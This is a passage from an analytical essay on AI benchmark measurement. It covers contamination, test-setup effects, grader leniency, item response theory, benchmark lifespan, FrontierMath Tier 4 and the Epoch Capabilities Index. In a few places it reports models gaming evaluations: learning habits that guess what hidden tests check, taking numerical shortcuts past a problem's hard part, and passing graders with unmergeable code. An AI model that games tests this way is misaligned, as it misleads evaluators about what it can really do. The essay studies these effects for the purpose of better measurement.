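An easier way to test for memorisation is to use items whose answer keys are wrong. A model that has memorised the benchmark will repeat the error, while one that can work out the answer should give a different one. Land (2026, *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*) looked for suspect items using a statistical method that estimates the ability of models and the difficulty of items together. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others.

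Land then checked how often reward models, which score other models' answers during training, agreed with the wrong labels. One agreed 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Skill is a poor explanation for that gap. It could come from contamination or from tuning the model until it scored well on that benchmark, and these figures are not enough to distinguish the two.

A developer can also raise scores without using any of a benchmark's items. For a test like SWE-bench, it could generate thousands of practice tasks that have the same format (a bug report, code and hidden tests) and reward the model for passing. The model would get better at fixing bugs, but it might also learn habits that help only with this kind of test, such as guessing which details the hidden tests will check. Testing on held-out items does not reveal this, because they have the same format.

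A better check is whether the gain carries over to other tests of the same skill. Epoch AI combines scores on many benchmarks into a general capability index, and has separate versions for software engineering and mathematics. Its *AI in math* reports that Anthropic's Claude models do better on software, and worse on mathematics, than their general scores would predict. Because the software index combines several benchmarks, tuning to any one is unlikely to explain the pattern. It looks more like real specialisation, although benchmarks with similar formats could all reward the same narrow habits.

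### Changes in the test setup

The same model can get different scores when testers change its tools, prompts or computing budget. In *First Proof*, a series of tests on research mathematics, GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten problems for $36. ProofCouncil, which runs the same model inside more elaborate software, solved nine for $1,888 (First Proof, October 2026). A chart mixing both kinds of result could appear to show a jump in capability when only the software and spending had changed.

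A token limit that is too low can hold scores down. Epoch AI originally limited models to 100,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, on each FrontierMath problem. GPT-5 scored 25% under that limit and 29% with a limit ten times higher. It had exceeded the original limit on only 3% of the problems, so raising the limit could directly account for at most about three of the four points gained. The remaining point may be ordinary variation between runs.

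Access to tools can also raise scores. In the same collection of runs, ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems that no other system had solved. Epoch AI thinks this is probably because only ChatGPT Agent could search the web, which helps with problems that depend on obscure results.

One remedy is to test every model in the same setup. The Center for AI Safety does this in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, using one simple command-line program instead of each developer's own software. This makes the comparison fair in one sense, but it can underrate a model trained to work with other tools, which is a more serious problem in safety tests.

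Another remedy is to report scores at several reasoning budgets. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6*, a safety report on that model, plots performance against the amount of reasoning instead of giving a single score. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the test has not yet reached the model's limit. The best record of growth over years would probably include both results from a fixed setup and the best result anyone can get with current tools. When a setup does change, testers should run a few older models in the new one so readers can see how much the change alone moved the scores.

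### Work that passes the tests but not review

Automatic graders can also be too generous. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) studied this using pull requests (PRs), proposed code changes that a project's maintainers can accept ("merge") or reject.

METR had four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 changes written by five AI models, which were released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had already merged, and they did not know which changes came from AI. They accepted only 68% of the human fixes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

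On this adjusted scale, models scored 24 points lower when maintainers judged their changes than when automatic tests did, and METR concluded that about half the changes that passed the tests would not be merged. The maintainers rejected some for poor code quality, and others because they broke other code or did not fix the problem. The models had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise after feedback. METR expects better prompting to fix many of the faults, so the result shows that test scores are limited evidence of useful work, but not necessarily that the models are incapable of it.

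A constant gap between the maintainers' scores and the automatic ones would not affect the trend, so for tracking growth it matters most whether the gap is changing. METR estimated that the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic ones, with a standard error of 5.5. When it counted only models that had been the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. These estimates are weak evidence that SWE-bench Verified overstates the rate of progress, though there is strong evidence that it overstates usefulness.

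METR also checked for the opposite mistake, in which tests reject good work, and found it in only 1 of 27 problems. OpenAI found faults in 59.4% of the tasks it audited, but it had deliberately chosen tasks that a strong model struggled with, and it counted those whose tests could reject a correct solution. METR counted only problems where the tests had in fact rejected one. A problem with an unfair test might not appear in METR's count, because a model's bad solution would have failed a fair test too.

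Having people review a sample of the passing work would show how often the grader passes work it should fail. *First Proof* goes further and has thirty experts grade every solution, including its writing and citations. They judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions, a weakness that checking only the final answer would have missed. Having experts grade every solution is practical for ten problems but would be very expensive for a thousand.

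### Diagnosing a flat score

When a benchmark's top score stops rising, four checks can narrow down the cause. None is enough on its own, as the table shows.

| Check | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Audit the failed items, and a sample of the passed ones | A ceiling caused by faulty items or graders | Whether models lack the ability or the computing power |
| Rerun with more computing power and better tools | A limit set by the test's budget or setup | Whether the remaining items are hard or faulty |
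| Test on fresh, equivalent items | Large effects from memorised answers | Training aimed at the format |
| Compare with an independent benchmark | A general plateau, if scores there are still rising | Whether a flat score on both reflects the models or a shared fault |

The audit should come first, because faulty items can make the other results misleading. It should estimate the benchmark's true ceiling. If the best model fails 20% of the items and experts find that faulty items account for 18 of those 20 points, the benchmark has almost no room left to measure improvement. If faulty items account for only two points, the flat score needs another explanation. Auditors should not know which model failed which item, and they should also check items that models passed, since those reveal tests that accept wrong answers and models that had seen the answers.

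For the second check, testers should raise the budget until the score stops changing, and run each item many times. In Epoch AI's experiment, GPT-5 solved 29% of FrontierMath's main set in one run and 46% at least once in 32 runs. Guessing almost never works on these problems, so GPT-5 could solve many that it did not solve reliably. Even after the average score levels off, a model can therefore score much higher just by solving the same problems more consistently.

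Repeated failure is harder to interpret. Epoch AI picked ten problems that no model had solved and ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each, without success. But a model that gets each step of a ten-step problem right half the time will solve the whole problem only about once in 1,000 runs, so it would need about 710 runs to have an even chance of solving it at least once. Reruns also cannot distinguish a very hard problem from one with a wrong answer key, and FrontierMath turned out to have many wrong keys.

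Contamination can keep top scores flat while capability grows. If an older model's score was inflated by memorised test items, a newer model that has memorised less may be more capable and still only match that score. The newer model would score higher than the older one on fresh items. The new items must be as difficult as the old ones, which testers can check with a model trained before either set existed. If that model scores the same on both sets while a frontier model scores 85% on the old set and 75% on the new one, about ten points of the frontier model's score on the old set probably came from exposure to its items.

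Without this step, scores on new items can be misleading. GPT-6 Astra solved two more problems in *First Proof*'s third batch than its developer's previous entry solved in the second. But the batches contained different problems, and ten problems are too few to show how much of the gain came from the model.

The independent benchmark should measure the same ability but have different authors, sources, formats and graders. SWE-Bench Pro was a poor check on SWE-bench Verified because both took their tasks from the histories of software projects and had tests that rejected correct solutions. A benchmark with newly written tasks and human graders would have been better. If scores on such a benchmark are still rising, the ability has not reached a general plateau, and the first benchmark either can no longer measure improvement or measures something narrower. If scores are flat there too, and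 the first benchmark has passed the other three checks, a plateau becomes the leading explanation, and the next step is to test statistically whether the trend has changed.

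## Choosing the range of difficulty when growth is unknown

A benchmark is of little use if its items are far too easy or too hard for the models tested, even if it has a correct answer key, a fair grader and fresh items. Item response theory, a family of statistical models that places test-takers and items on one scale, lets benchmark makers calculate how much less useful a benchmark would be if they guessed wrong about future growth.

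### How much one item reveals

Item response theory comes from educational testing. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its original purpose was to compare students who had taken exams of different difficulty. The two-parameter version gives each item a difficulty, *b*, and a discrimination, *a*. An AI model with ability *θ* answers the item correctly with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

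When an AI model's ability equals an item's difficulty, its probability of passing is 50%. The item's discrimination, *a*, determines how quickly that probability changes as ability moves above or below the difficulty. If *a* is 4, an AI model half a unit above the difficulty passes 88% of the time, and one half a unit below it passes 12% of the time.

An item's information measures how much one answer narrows down the model's ability. The formula is

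information = *a*²*p*(1 − *p*)

*Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) explains that an item gives the most information about a model when the model has a 50% chance of passing it, because the result is then hardest to predict. Information varies with *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of passing. This term falls from 0.25 at 50% to 0.0475 at 95%, about a fifth as much, and to 0.0099 at 99%, about a twenty-fifth. If a model passes an item 95% of the time, a slightly better model will also nearly always pass it, so a pass does little to distinguish the two.

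The information from separate items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1/√(total information). So 100 items that a model passes half the time give about as much information as 526 items that it passes 95% of the time. With the same number of items, the standard error is 2.3 times as large at a 95% pass rate as at 50%.

The essay *A benchmark is a sensor* gives a larger loss of precision for FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. A score of 50% would place a model on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's general capability scale, to within 0.75 points, while a score of 95% would place it only to within 4. The essay assumes that scores are as noisy near the ceiling as in the middle, and admits that this is a poor fit. Epoch AI's own method assumes that the noise shrinks towards 0% and 100%, in which case the error grows by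 the same factor of 2.3.

### How long a benchmark stays useful

The same curve can describe the average score on a whole benchmark, with *a* as the benchmark's slope. Rearranging the equation gives

*a*(*θ* − *b*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The right-hand side is −2.197 at a score of 10% and 2.197 at 90%. To move from 10% to 90%, ability must therefore rise by 4.39/*a*. If the best models gain *g* units of ability a year, the time this takes is

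useful life in years = 4.39 / (*a* × *g*)

The limits of 10% and 90% are a convention. At either one, an item still provides 36% of its peak information.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fits a capability growth rate of 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. At that rate and with a slope of 5, the benchmark lasts 1.6 years. It lasts 3.2 years if growth is half as fast, and less than ten months if growth is twice as fast.

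If capability does not grow, the best model's score stays the same and the formula has no finite answer. A benchmark on which that model scores 50% at release would remain informative indefinitely, while one on which it scores 2% would never become useful. At 0.55 units of growth a year, the score on the second benchmark would reach 10% after about seven months, so its makers are relying on continued growth.

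Real benchmarks have very different slopes. Epoch AI gives a slope of 0.21 per ECI point for ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and 0.08 for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, so going from 10% to 90% takes about 21 points on ARC-AGI and 55 on WeirdML. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 on the ECI by definition, and Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts GPT-6 Astra at 166 about 13 months later. At that pace, a benchmark like ARC-AGI would last 1.4 years and one like WeirdML 3.7 years. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* says that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so the formula is roughly right.

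Designers can partly choose how steeply a benchmark's average score rises with model ability. If every item has the same difficulty, the average score rises as steeply as the chance of solving a single item. If the items range from easy to very hard, the average score rises more slowly and the benchmark stays useful for longer. But fewer items are then close to any one model's ability, so each score measures that ability less precisely.

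### Dividing 100 items among three futures

An example shows how large this trade-off is. The figures are original calculations from the formulas above, not published results.

A team can build at most 100 items, each with a discrimination of 4. Today's best model has an ability of 0. In two years, the best model's ability could be 0, 1.1 (the expected growth of 0.55 a year), or 2.2. The team can set every item's difficulty at 1.1 or divide the items equally among the three levels. The table shows the standard error of the future model's estimated ability.

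| Ability in two years | All items at 1.1 | Items divided equally |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no growth) | 0.23 | 0.085 |
| 1.1 (expected growth) | 0.05 | 0.083 |
| 2.2 (twice the expected growth) | 0.23 | 0.085 |

At the expected rate of growth, an error of 0.05 is about one month of progress, 0.085 is just under two months, and 0.23 is five months. Concentrating the items reduces the error by less than a month if the team's forecast is right and increases it by about three months if the forecast is wrong.

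The 0.23 also makes the concentrated test look better than it is. A model at 2.2 would pass each item 98.8% of the time, so it would have about a 30% chance of getting all 100 right, and a perfect score sets no upper limit on the model's ability. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which covers medical questions, handles extreme results by combining the answers with a prior assumption about ability. This keeps the estimate finite, but the upper limit for a model with a perfect score comes from the assumption.

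The two designs provide almost the same information on average across the three futures, 146 units for the concentrated design and 142 for the divided one. Wherever an item is placed, it provides 4 units of information about a model at its own level and very little about a model whose level is 1.1 units away. Moving items therefore changes how much information the benchmark provides in each future, but hardly changes the total.

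The choice therefore depends on how much the team minds a bad outcome. If it wants the most information on average, it should concentrate the items whenever it thinks the expected growth is more than 32% likely. If it wants the smallest average standard error, it needs to be 81% sure of that growth, or 91% sure if it wants the smallest average squared error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily. The recent record of AI forecasts makes it hard to justify that much confidence two years ahead, so dividing the items is usually the better choice.

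Dividing the items also keeps the benchmark useful for longer. If capability grows by 0.55 units a year, scores rise from 10% to 90% in two years on the concentrated version and in 4.8 years on the divided version. The main drawback is lower precision. The team would need about 286 items instead of 100 to bring the error down to 0.05 in all three futures.

Real items would not have exactly three levels of difficulty. A model with ability halfway between two of these levels would have a standard error of 0.10, so it makes sense to add items of intermediate difficulty.

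### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath shows how quickly models can learn to solve problems that experts expected to stay difficult. When Epoch AI released the original problems in November 2024, leading models solved fewer than 2%. The mathematician Terence Tao thought AI might need several more years to solve the hardest ones, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Models improved so fast that Epoch AI added a harder level, Tier 4, in July 2025. It had 50 research-level problems, 48 of them private, and Epoch AI wrote that AI might not solve some of them for decades.

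QbitAI reports that the best score at launch was about 5%. In *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, Wolf (2025) gives 6.3%, or three of 48 problems, and reports that most leading models scored zero. The later scores on the first version come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* and report on GPT-5.4. The scores on the corrected version of June 2026 come from QbitAI.

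| Model | Version | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | First, 48 private problems | 6.3% |
| GPT-5 Pro | First | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | First | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | First | 38% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Corrected, 41 private problems | 83.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Corrected | 90.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Corrected | 97.6% |

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra's score was equivalent to solving 40 of the 41 problems. It also solved the only problem that no AI had solved before, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the model's scores as 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, so a single release left almost no room to measure further progress on several tests.

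Few people expected this. In May 2026, traders in Manifold's prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* gave only a 4% chance to a score of 90% or more by the end of the year. The range they considered most likely was 60–70%.

The useful-life formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate the growth rate from this record. On the scale of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the best score rose by 6.4 in 14 months, or about 5.5 a year. At that rate, the best score goes from 10% to 90% in less than ten months. A version without faulty problems would probably have lasted somewhat longer, because those problems lowered the early scores and correcting them then raised the scores.

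The 5.5 is the slope multiplied by the growth rate, and Tier 4's scores alone are not enough to tell the two apart. A slope of 5 with growth of 1.1 units a year would produce the same climb as a slope of 10 with growth of 0.55. A steep rise on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that capability growth has sped up, because the problems may just be close together in difficulty.

Tier 4 also had too few problems to rank similar models. Gemini 3 Pro scored 19%, give or take about six percentage points, and GPT-5 Pro beat the previous record, held by Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, by one problem. But Epoch AI included three easier tiers, starting at roughly the level of hard undergraduate problems, which could still separate models that scored zero on Tier 4.

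Scores on its successor, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom), start even closer to zero. Of its 68 open mathematical conjectures, GPT-6 Astra settled two and four other AIs settled none. The benchmark has a great deal of headroom if growth continues, but if growth stopped now, it would never distinguish between those four AIs.

### The supply of hard items

Unlike the team in the worked example, a real team can't write as many hard items as it wants and doesn't know how hard they are.

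Hard items are expensive because few people can write them. To finish Tier 4, Epoch AI brought several dozen mathematicians together for a two-day retreat. It paid their travel expenses and asked each to prepare a problem in advance, based on a technique from their own research. QbitAI says each problem took its author several weeks.

Checking the hardest problems is expensive too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that the audit of FrontierMath needed a thorough human review, even with AI to flag suspect problems. Epoch AI then corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, 38% in total. At that rate, a team that wants 50 sound problems should budget for far more than 50 drafts. Timing people on such long tasks would add to the cost.

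The difficulty of an item is also unknown until some model solves it. If every model fails, the item could be slightly beyond them or impossible. For example, GPT-5 failed all ten FrontierMath problems in Epoch AI's rerun experiment 132 times each, which makes a success rate above about 2.2% unlikely on any of them. With a discrimination of 4, each problem is then probably at least 0.94 units above GPT-5's ability, or 21 months of growth at 0.55 units a year, but the failures set no upper limit on its difficulty.

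Whole benchmarks have the same problem. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models' scores on them are near zero, where the curve is almost flat. A team that relies on such estimates may expect a benchmark to last longer than it will.

An author's opinion of a problem is a useful but unreliable guide to its difficulty. A problem graded only on its final answer can be much easier than its author intended, because a model may find the answer without doing the hard part. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last Tier 4 problem to be solved, said that earlier AIs had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas GPT-6 Astra's solution was close to his own. The models' solutions to the three problems solved at launch also relied on correct assumptions that they had not properly justified.

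Giving credit for parts of a task can widen the range of difficulty it covers, which is useful when tasks are expensive to write. In a 2025 call for new tests of dangerous capabilities, Open Philanthropy asked for tasks that challenge world-class experts and take them days or more, so that the tests would resist saturation. It noted that separate subtasks can help distinguish weaker models, and it preferred fine-grained grading to pass or fail. Subtasks add easier items to a test with little extra writing. But ten stages of one task provide less information than ten separate tasks, because a model that misunderstands the task at the start may fail every stage.

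Easy items remain necessary even when frontier models pass nearly all of them. Both older and newer models can attempt them, so they act as anchors that put the two on the same scale. GPT-2 was far better than the original GPT, but both would score zero on FrontierMath. Epoch AI includes a model in the ECI only if at least four of its benchmark scores fall between 10% and 90%, so a suite of only very hard tests could not place most models. Easy items also help catch faults in the test setup. If a frontier model suddenly fails items that older models passed, the tools or the grader has probably broken.

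### Adaptive testing

When a benchmark covers a wide range of difficulty, testers learn almost nothing about a given model from many of the items. Adaptive testing skips most of these by choosing each item based on the model's earlier answers.

*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) applies this to an AI agent that its developers keep changing. The researchers first estimate the difficulty of each item from past runs. For a new run, the software assumes an ability of zero and predicts the chance of success on every item. It runs the most informative item, usually the one with a predicted chance closest to 50%, then updates the ability estimate and chooses again. It stops after a fixed number of items. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* instead ends the test once the standard error falls below a chosen threshold.

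In the divided design of the 100-item example, the 33 items at the model's own level provide between 91% and 95% of the information from all 100. An adaptive test could therefore cut the cost of a run by nearly two thirds, minus the cost of a few items used to find the right level. At $300 per item, the budget that Adamczewski and Bloom set for each conjecture, the cost would fall from $30,000 to a little over $10,000. The saving grows with the range of difficulty, because a smaller share of the items is then close to any one model's level.

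This makes a wide range more attractive, because the extra items add work when the team writes and checks them, but not in every run. It also suits a benchmark whose future users are unknown. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) simulated a model whose ability rose steadily during training and calculated which items of HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, would be most informative at each stage. The most informative items shifted from very easy at the start to very hard at the end.

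A cheaper alternative is to pick one informative subset and give it to every model. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes several ways to do this, including ranking items by their total information across a group of existing models. The results are expected to be less accurate for some individual models. For a benchmark that has to last, the larger danger is that the subset suits only today's models. The researchers discard items on which the models' results hardly vary, which would include any that every model fails. Those items could provide headroom later, so a team using this method should keep the discarded hard items and repeat the selection as models improve.

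Adaptive tests also need a different kind of score: testers should report the model's estimated ability instead of its pass rate. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* warns that the pass rate on the selected items may not match the pass rate on the full benchmark. An adaptive test keeps selecting items that the model passes about half the time, so a weak model and a strong one can both end up near 50%. A chart of those pass rates could stay flat for years while capability grew.

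That estimate depends on knowing how difficult the items are, which is hard to judge for items that no model has solved. If the software rates them as extremely hard, it will never choose them, and testers won't find out when a new model can solve some of them. Exam boards face a similar problem with new questions and often include a few that do not count towards the result. AI testers could likewise reserve a small part of every run for unsolved items, and move an item into the main test once models begin to solve it.

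## Joining many benchmarks into one long scale

Even a benchmark with a wide range of difficulty covers only a few years of progress. Tracking capability over a longer period requires combining results from many benchmarks. Ho and colleagues did this by applying the equation from item response theory to whole benchmarks, and the ECI is built on their method.

### How shared models link benchmarks

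The method assigns each model a capability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. These replace ability, item difficulty and discrimination in the earlier equation, so the predicted score depends on the slope multiplied by the gap between capability and difficulty.

Ho and colleagues used average scores because results on individual questions are not available for many benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Testing every model on every benchmark would have produced 6,802 scores, so about four fifths were missing. They then found the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimized the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. They left release dates and training compute out of the calculation, so they did not assume that newer models are better.

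The scale can tolerate empty cells because one model's scores on two benchmarks can be used to estimate the difference in their difficulty. In data from Epoch AI, one version of GPT-5 mini scored 78% on a mock mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath. Suppose both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1 per ECI point. By the equation, the competition's difficulty is then 12.7 points below the model's capability and FrontierMath's is 14.5 points above it, a gap of about 27 points. A model that scores 50% on FrontierMath is therefore about 27 points more capable than one that scores 50% on the competition, even if the two models have no benchmark in common.

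One shared model was enough in the example only because the example assumed the slopes. With two shared models, the relative slopes can also be estimated. For example, if the weaker model scores 50% on both benchmarks and the stronger model scores 73% on the first and 88% on the second, the second benchmark is twice as steep. More shared models help average out peculiarities, such as one model being unusually good at mathematics. Ho and colleagues left out any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

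Averaging scores makes a benchmark's weight depend on how its questions are grouped. If someone splits a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty and enters them separately, it counts about twice as much, even though the questions are the same.

### Choosing a zero and a unit

Benchmark scores cannot determine where the scale's zero is, because the equation uses only the difference between capability and difficulty. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty does not change the predicted scores. Benchmark scores also cannot determine the size of the unit, because doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves the predictions the same.

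Researchers therefore have to fix both by convention. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 ECI points and GPT-5 at 150. Those models score 1.81 and 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' scale, so one unit on that scale equals about 24 ECI points.

Percentage differences between scores on such a scale are meaningless because they depend on which scale is used. GPT-5's score is 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on one scale and 46% higher on the other.

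### Why new benchmarks look harder than they are

Ho and colleagues probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, which most models fail. For example, suppose the best model scores 2% on a benchmark with a slope of 5 on their scale. The equation places the benchmark 0.78 units above the model. If it were really 1.38 units above, the predicted score would be 0.1%. The two predictions differ by only two percentage points, while the typical error of the whole fit is about ten, so the scores barely distinguish the two positions. Yet the 0.6 units between them represent more than a year of progress at the growth rate Ho and colleagues found.

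The slope is uncertain too. A score of 2% fits a slope of 2.5 and a distance of 1.56 units just as well. The estimated difficulty of such a benchmark may fall once better models reach the middle of its range, even though its questions have not changed.

Faulty items cause a different error at the top of the range. The equation assumes that a good enough model can score 100%. If faults limit a benchmark to 90%, every model that has mastered it will score 90%, and the equation will place them all the same distance above the benchmark's difficulty. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), which extends the method, suggests adding a ceiling for each benchmark so that saturation is not mistaken for extreme difficulty.

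### What the scale shows

The best models' growth rate of 0.55 units a year has a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Ho and colleagues repeated the calculation 100 times, leaving out a random subset of the benchmarks each time. The median rate was 0.54, and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64, so the finding does not depend on a few benchmarks. Including models from before 2023 lowered the rate to 0.42, but the data for those years are sparse.

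They also looked for signs that companies had tuned their models to well-known tests. Capability estimates were 0.12 units higher when based on benchmarks that AI companies report than when based on those they don't. That is about a fifth of a year's progress, and random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps of that size.

The scale also agrees fairly well with METR's time horizon, which Ho and colleagues did not use to build it. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models that had both measures, and tested it on the rest. The line accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm (*R*² = 0.85). The same test on each of the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data gave a median *R*² of 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon.

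On the fitted line, the time horizon doubles with each gain of 0.19 units, so growth of 0.55 units a year corresponds to a doubling about every four months.

### The current ECI

Epoch AI updates the ECI as new models and benchmarks appear. Its *Overview* puts the number of benchmarks at 41, and Epoch AI announced in July 2026 that seven of its latest additions also feed into the index. Using data from 1 September, Epoch AI estimated that the best reasoning models had been gaining 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for earlier models. Researchers dispute how much of that increase is real.

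In November 2026, Epoch AI's Alexander Barry and Emilia Álvarez moved the index to a Bayesian model. The earlier method found the single set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best matched the scores. The new one produces thousands of plausible sets and reports each AI model's average capability across them, with the range containing 90% of the values. It also allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others.

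Epoch AI says the new method gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. Such comparisons are useful because models share much of their uncertainty. In the September data, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 (range 159.3 to 165.8) and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 (range 159.0 to 164.9). If the hardest benchmarks are easier than estimated, both scores are too high. Counting how often one model beats the other across the plausible sets cancels out such shared errors, while comparing the two ranges does not.

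The ranges also depend on the choice of anchors. The two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, have no uncertainty because their scores are fixed by definition. In September, the range was less than four points wide for GPT-5 Pro, which scored close to an anchor, and about 18 points wide for LLaMA-7B, a small model from 2023 that scored 96.

A model's score can change after its release because Epoch AI re-estimates everything whenever it adds data. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and 153.1 in the September data. One point is about a month of progress at the recent pace, so comparisons between models should use scores from the same version of the index.

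Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that each subject-specific index is scaled to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. The mathematics index can therefore show that a model is unusually good at mathematics, but not whether mathematical ability is growing faster than ability in software engineering.

### Order and distance

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so in theory a gain from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. A straight line on a chart of ECI scores means steady progress only if this is true.

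Equal steps on a numerical scale do not always represent equal differences in what is being measured. The Mohs scale ranks minerals by which can scratch which, with topaz at 8, corundum at 9 and diamond at 10. Laboratory measurements show that the gap in hardness between corundum and diamond is much larger than the gap between topaz and corundum. If a manufacturer's best material went from 8 to 9 to 10 in successive years, those numbers would not show whether its progress was steady. A scale that gives only the order is called ordinal. Degrees Celsius form an interval scale, on which the difference between 10 and 20 degrees is the same as that between 20 and 30.

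Critics of capability indices argue that benchmark scores can be used to rank models but not to determine the distances between them, and that those distances come from the curve the researchers chose. The psychologist Joel Michell has long made a similar objection to psychological tests. He argues that psychologists assume mental abilities can be measured in equal units without having shown that they can.

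An example shows how much the curve can matter. Suppose the best models in four successive years score 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% on a benchmark. The table gives each year's gain in capability under three curves, with the first gain set to 1.

| Assumed curve | 50% to 73% | 73% to 88% | 88% to 95% | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line that stops at 0% and 100% | 1 | 0.65 | 0.30 | Slowing |
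| Logistic curve, as in the ECI | 1 | 1.00 | 0.96 | Steady |
| Heavy-tailed (Cauchy) curve, which approaches 100% more slowly | 1 | 1.86 | 4.30 | Speeding up |

Ho and colleagues fitted the first two curves to their real data. The straight line explained 86.8% of the variation in scores and the logistic curve 86.4%. They also did about equally well in cross-validation, which tests a model on scores held back from the fitting. These results gave little reason to prefer the logistic curve, which Ho and colleagues had chosen partly for its simplicity and partly because benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shape over time.

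Using many benchmarks narrows the choice of curve only if every benchmark's curve has the same shape apart from its position and steepness. Without that assumption, one could replace every capability *C* with 2^*C* and redraw each curve to match. The predicted scores and rankings would stay the same, but steady growth in capability would become exponential.

There is no strong reason to expect different benchmarks to have curves of the same shape. For example, a benchmark with many easy items, many very hard ones and few in between has a curve with a flat stretch in the middle, unlike any logistic curve.

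Benchmark makers can also affect the apparent trend, because they write tests for the models of their day. If capability growth slowed while new benchmarks became better at separating similar models, scores could keep rising as fast as before. The calculation can attribute the rise to this sharper separation instead of better models, but only by relying on the assumed shape of the curve relating capability to score. This is one reason people dispute whether progress sped up in 2024.

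The objection also concerns what the units measure. A gain of one ECI point multiplies a model's odds of success by about 1.23 on ARC-AGI and 1.08 on WeirdML, because the two benchmarks have different slopes. If every benchmark in a suite had the same slope, a point would multiply the odds by the same amount on all of them, but building such a suite would mean rejecting many useful tests. Even then, the unit would describe success on benchmark questions, and a model with twice the odds of answering a mathematics question correctly doesn't necessarily have twice the mathematical ability.

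These doubts affect comparisons between model improvements. Ho and colleagues estimate that the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 1.0 units, compared with 0.6 from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although the earlier improvement seemed larger to many users. They suggest that users noticed the later improvement less because it came in smaller steps, or that the estimates for older models are unreliable. If the critics are right, a different curve could also change which improvement looks larger.

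AI companies also rely on distances along the scale. Anthropic has its own version of the index. It fitted a straight line to eight of its best models and found a slope of 13.6 points a year, according to a passage quoted in the comments on *Over eight months of progress in two*. Claude Opus 4.7 was about one point above the line, which Anthropic considered consistent with the earlier trend. If the index used a different curve, the same eight models might not lie close to a straight line.

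### How much survives the objection

The order of models stays the same, except among those with close scores, and some useful findings need only that order. For example, GPT-4 led the ECI for roughly a year, while the next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Stretching part of the scale would not change the length of these leads, though it also depends on how often companies release models.

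A complete halt could also be detected on any of these curves, provided some of the benchmarks still have room for scores to rise. If new models are no better than old ones, the difference between them is zero however the scale is stretched. A slowdown is harder to establish because it requires comparing the sizes of two gains, which depend on how the scale is stretched.

A second defence of the scale is that it predicts scores. One capability number per model, combined with each benchmark's difficulty and slope, explains most of the variation in results. Arbitrary numbers could not do this. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* predicted held-out scores better by giving each model four abilities, so one number misses something. But good predictions are weak evidence about distances on the scale, since the straight line and the logistic curve predicted about equally well.

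Measures from outside the benchmarks could provide better evidence. The relation between the capability scale and time horizon is encouraging, because if the upper half of the scale were badly stretched, the line relating capability to the logarithm of time horizon should bend. But Ho and colleagues had both measurements for only about 26 models. Capability and time horizon also rose over the same period, so even a noticeably bent relation could have a high *R*².

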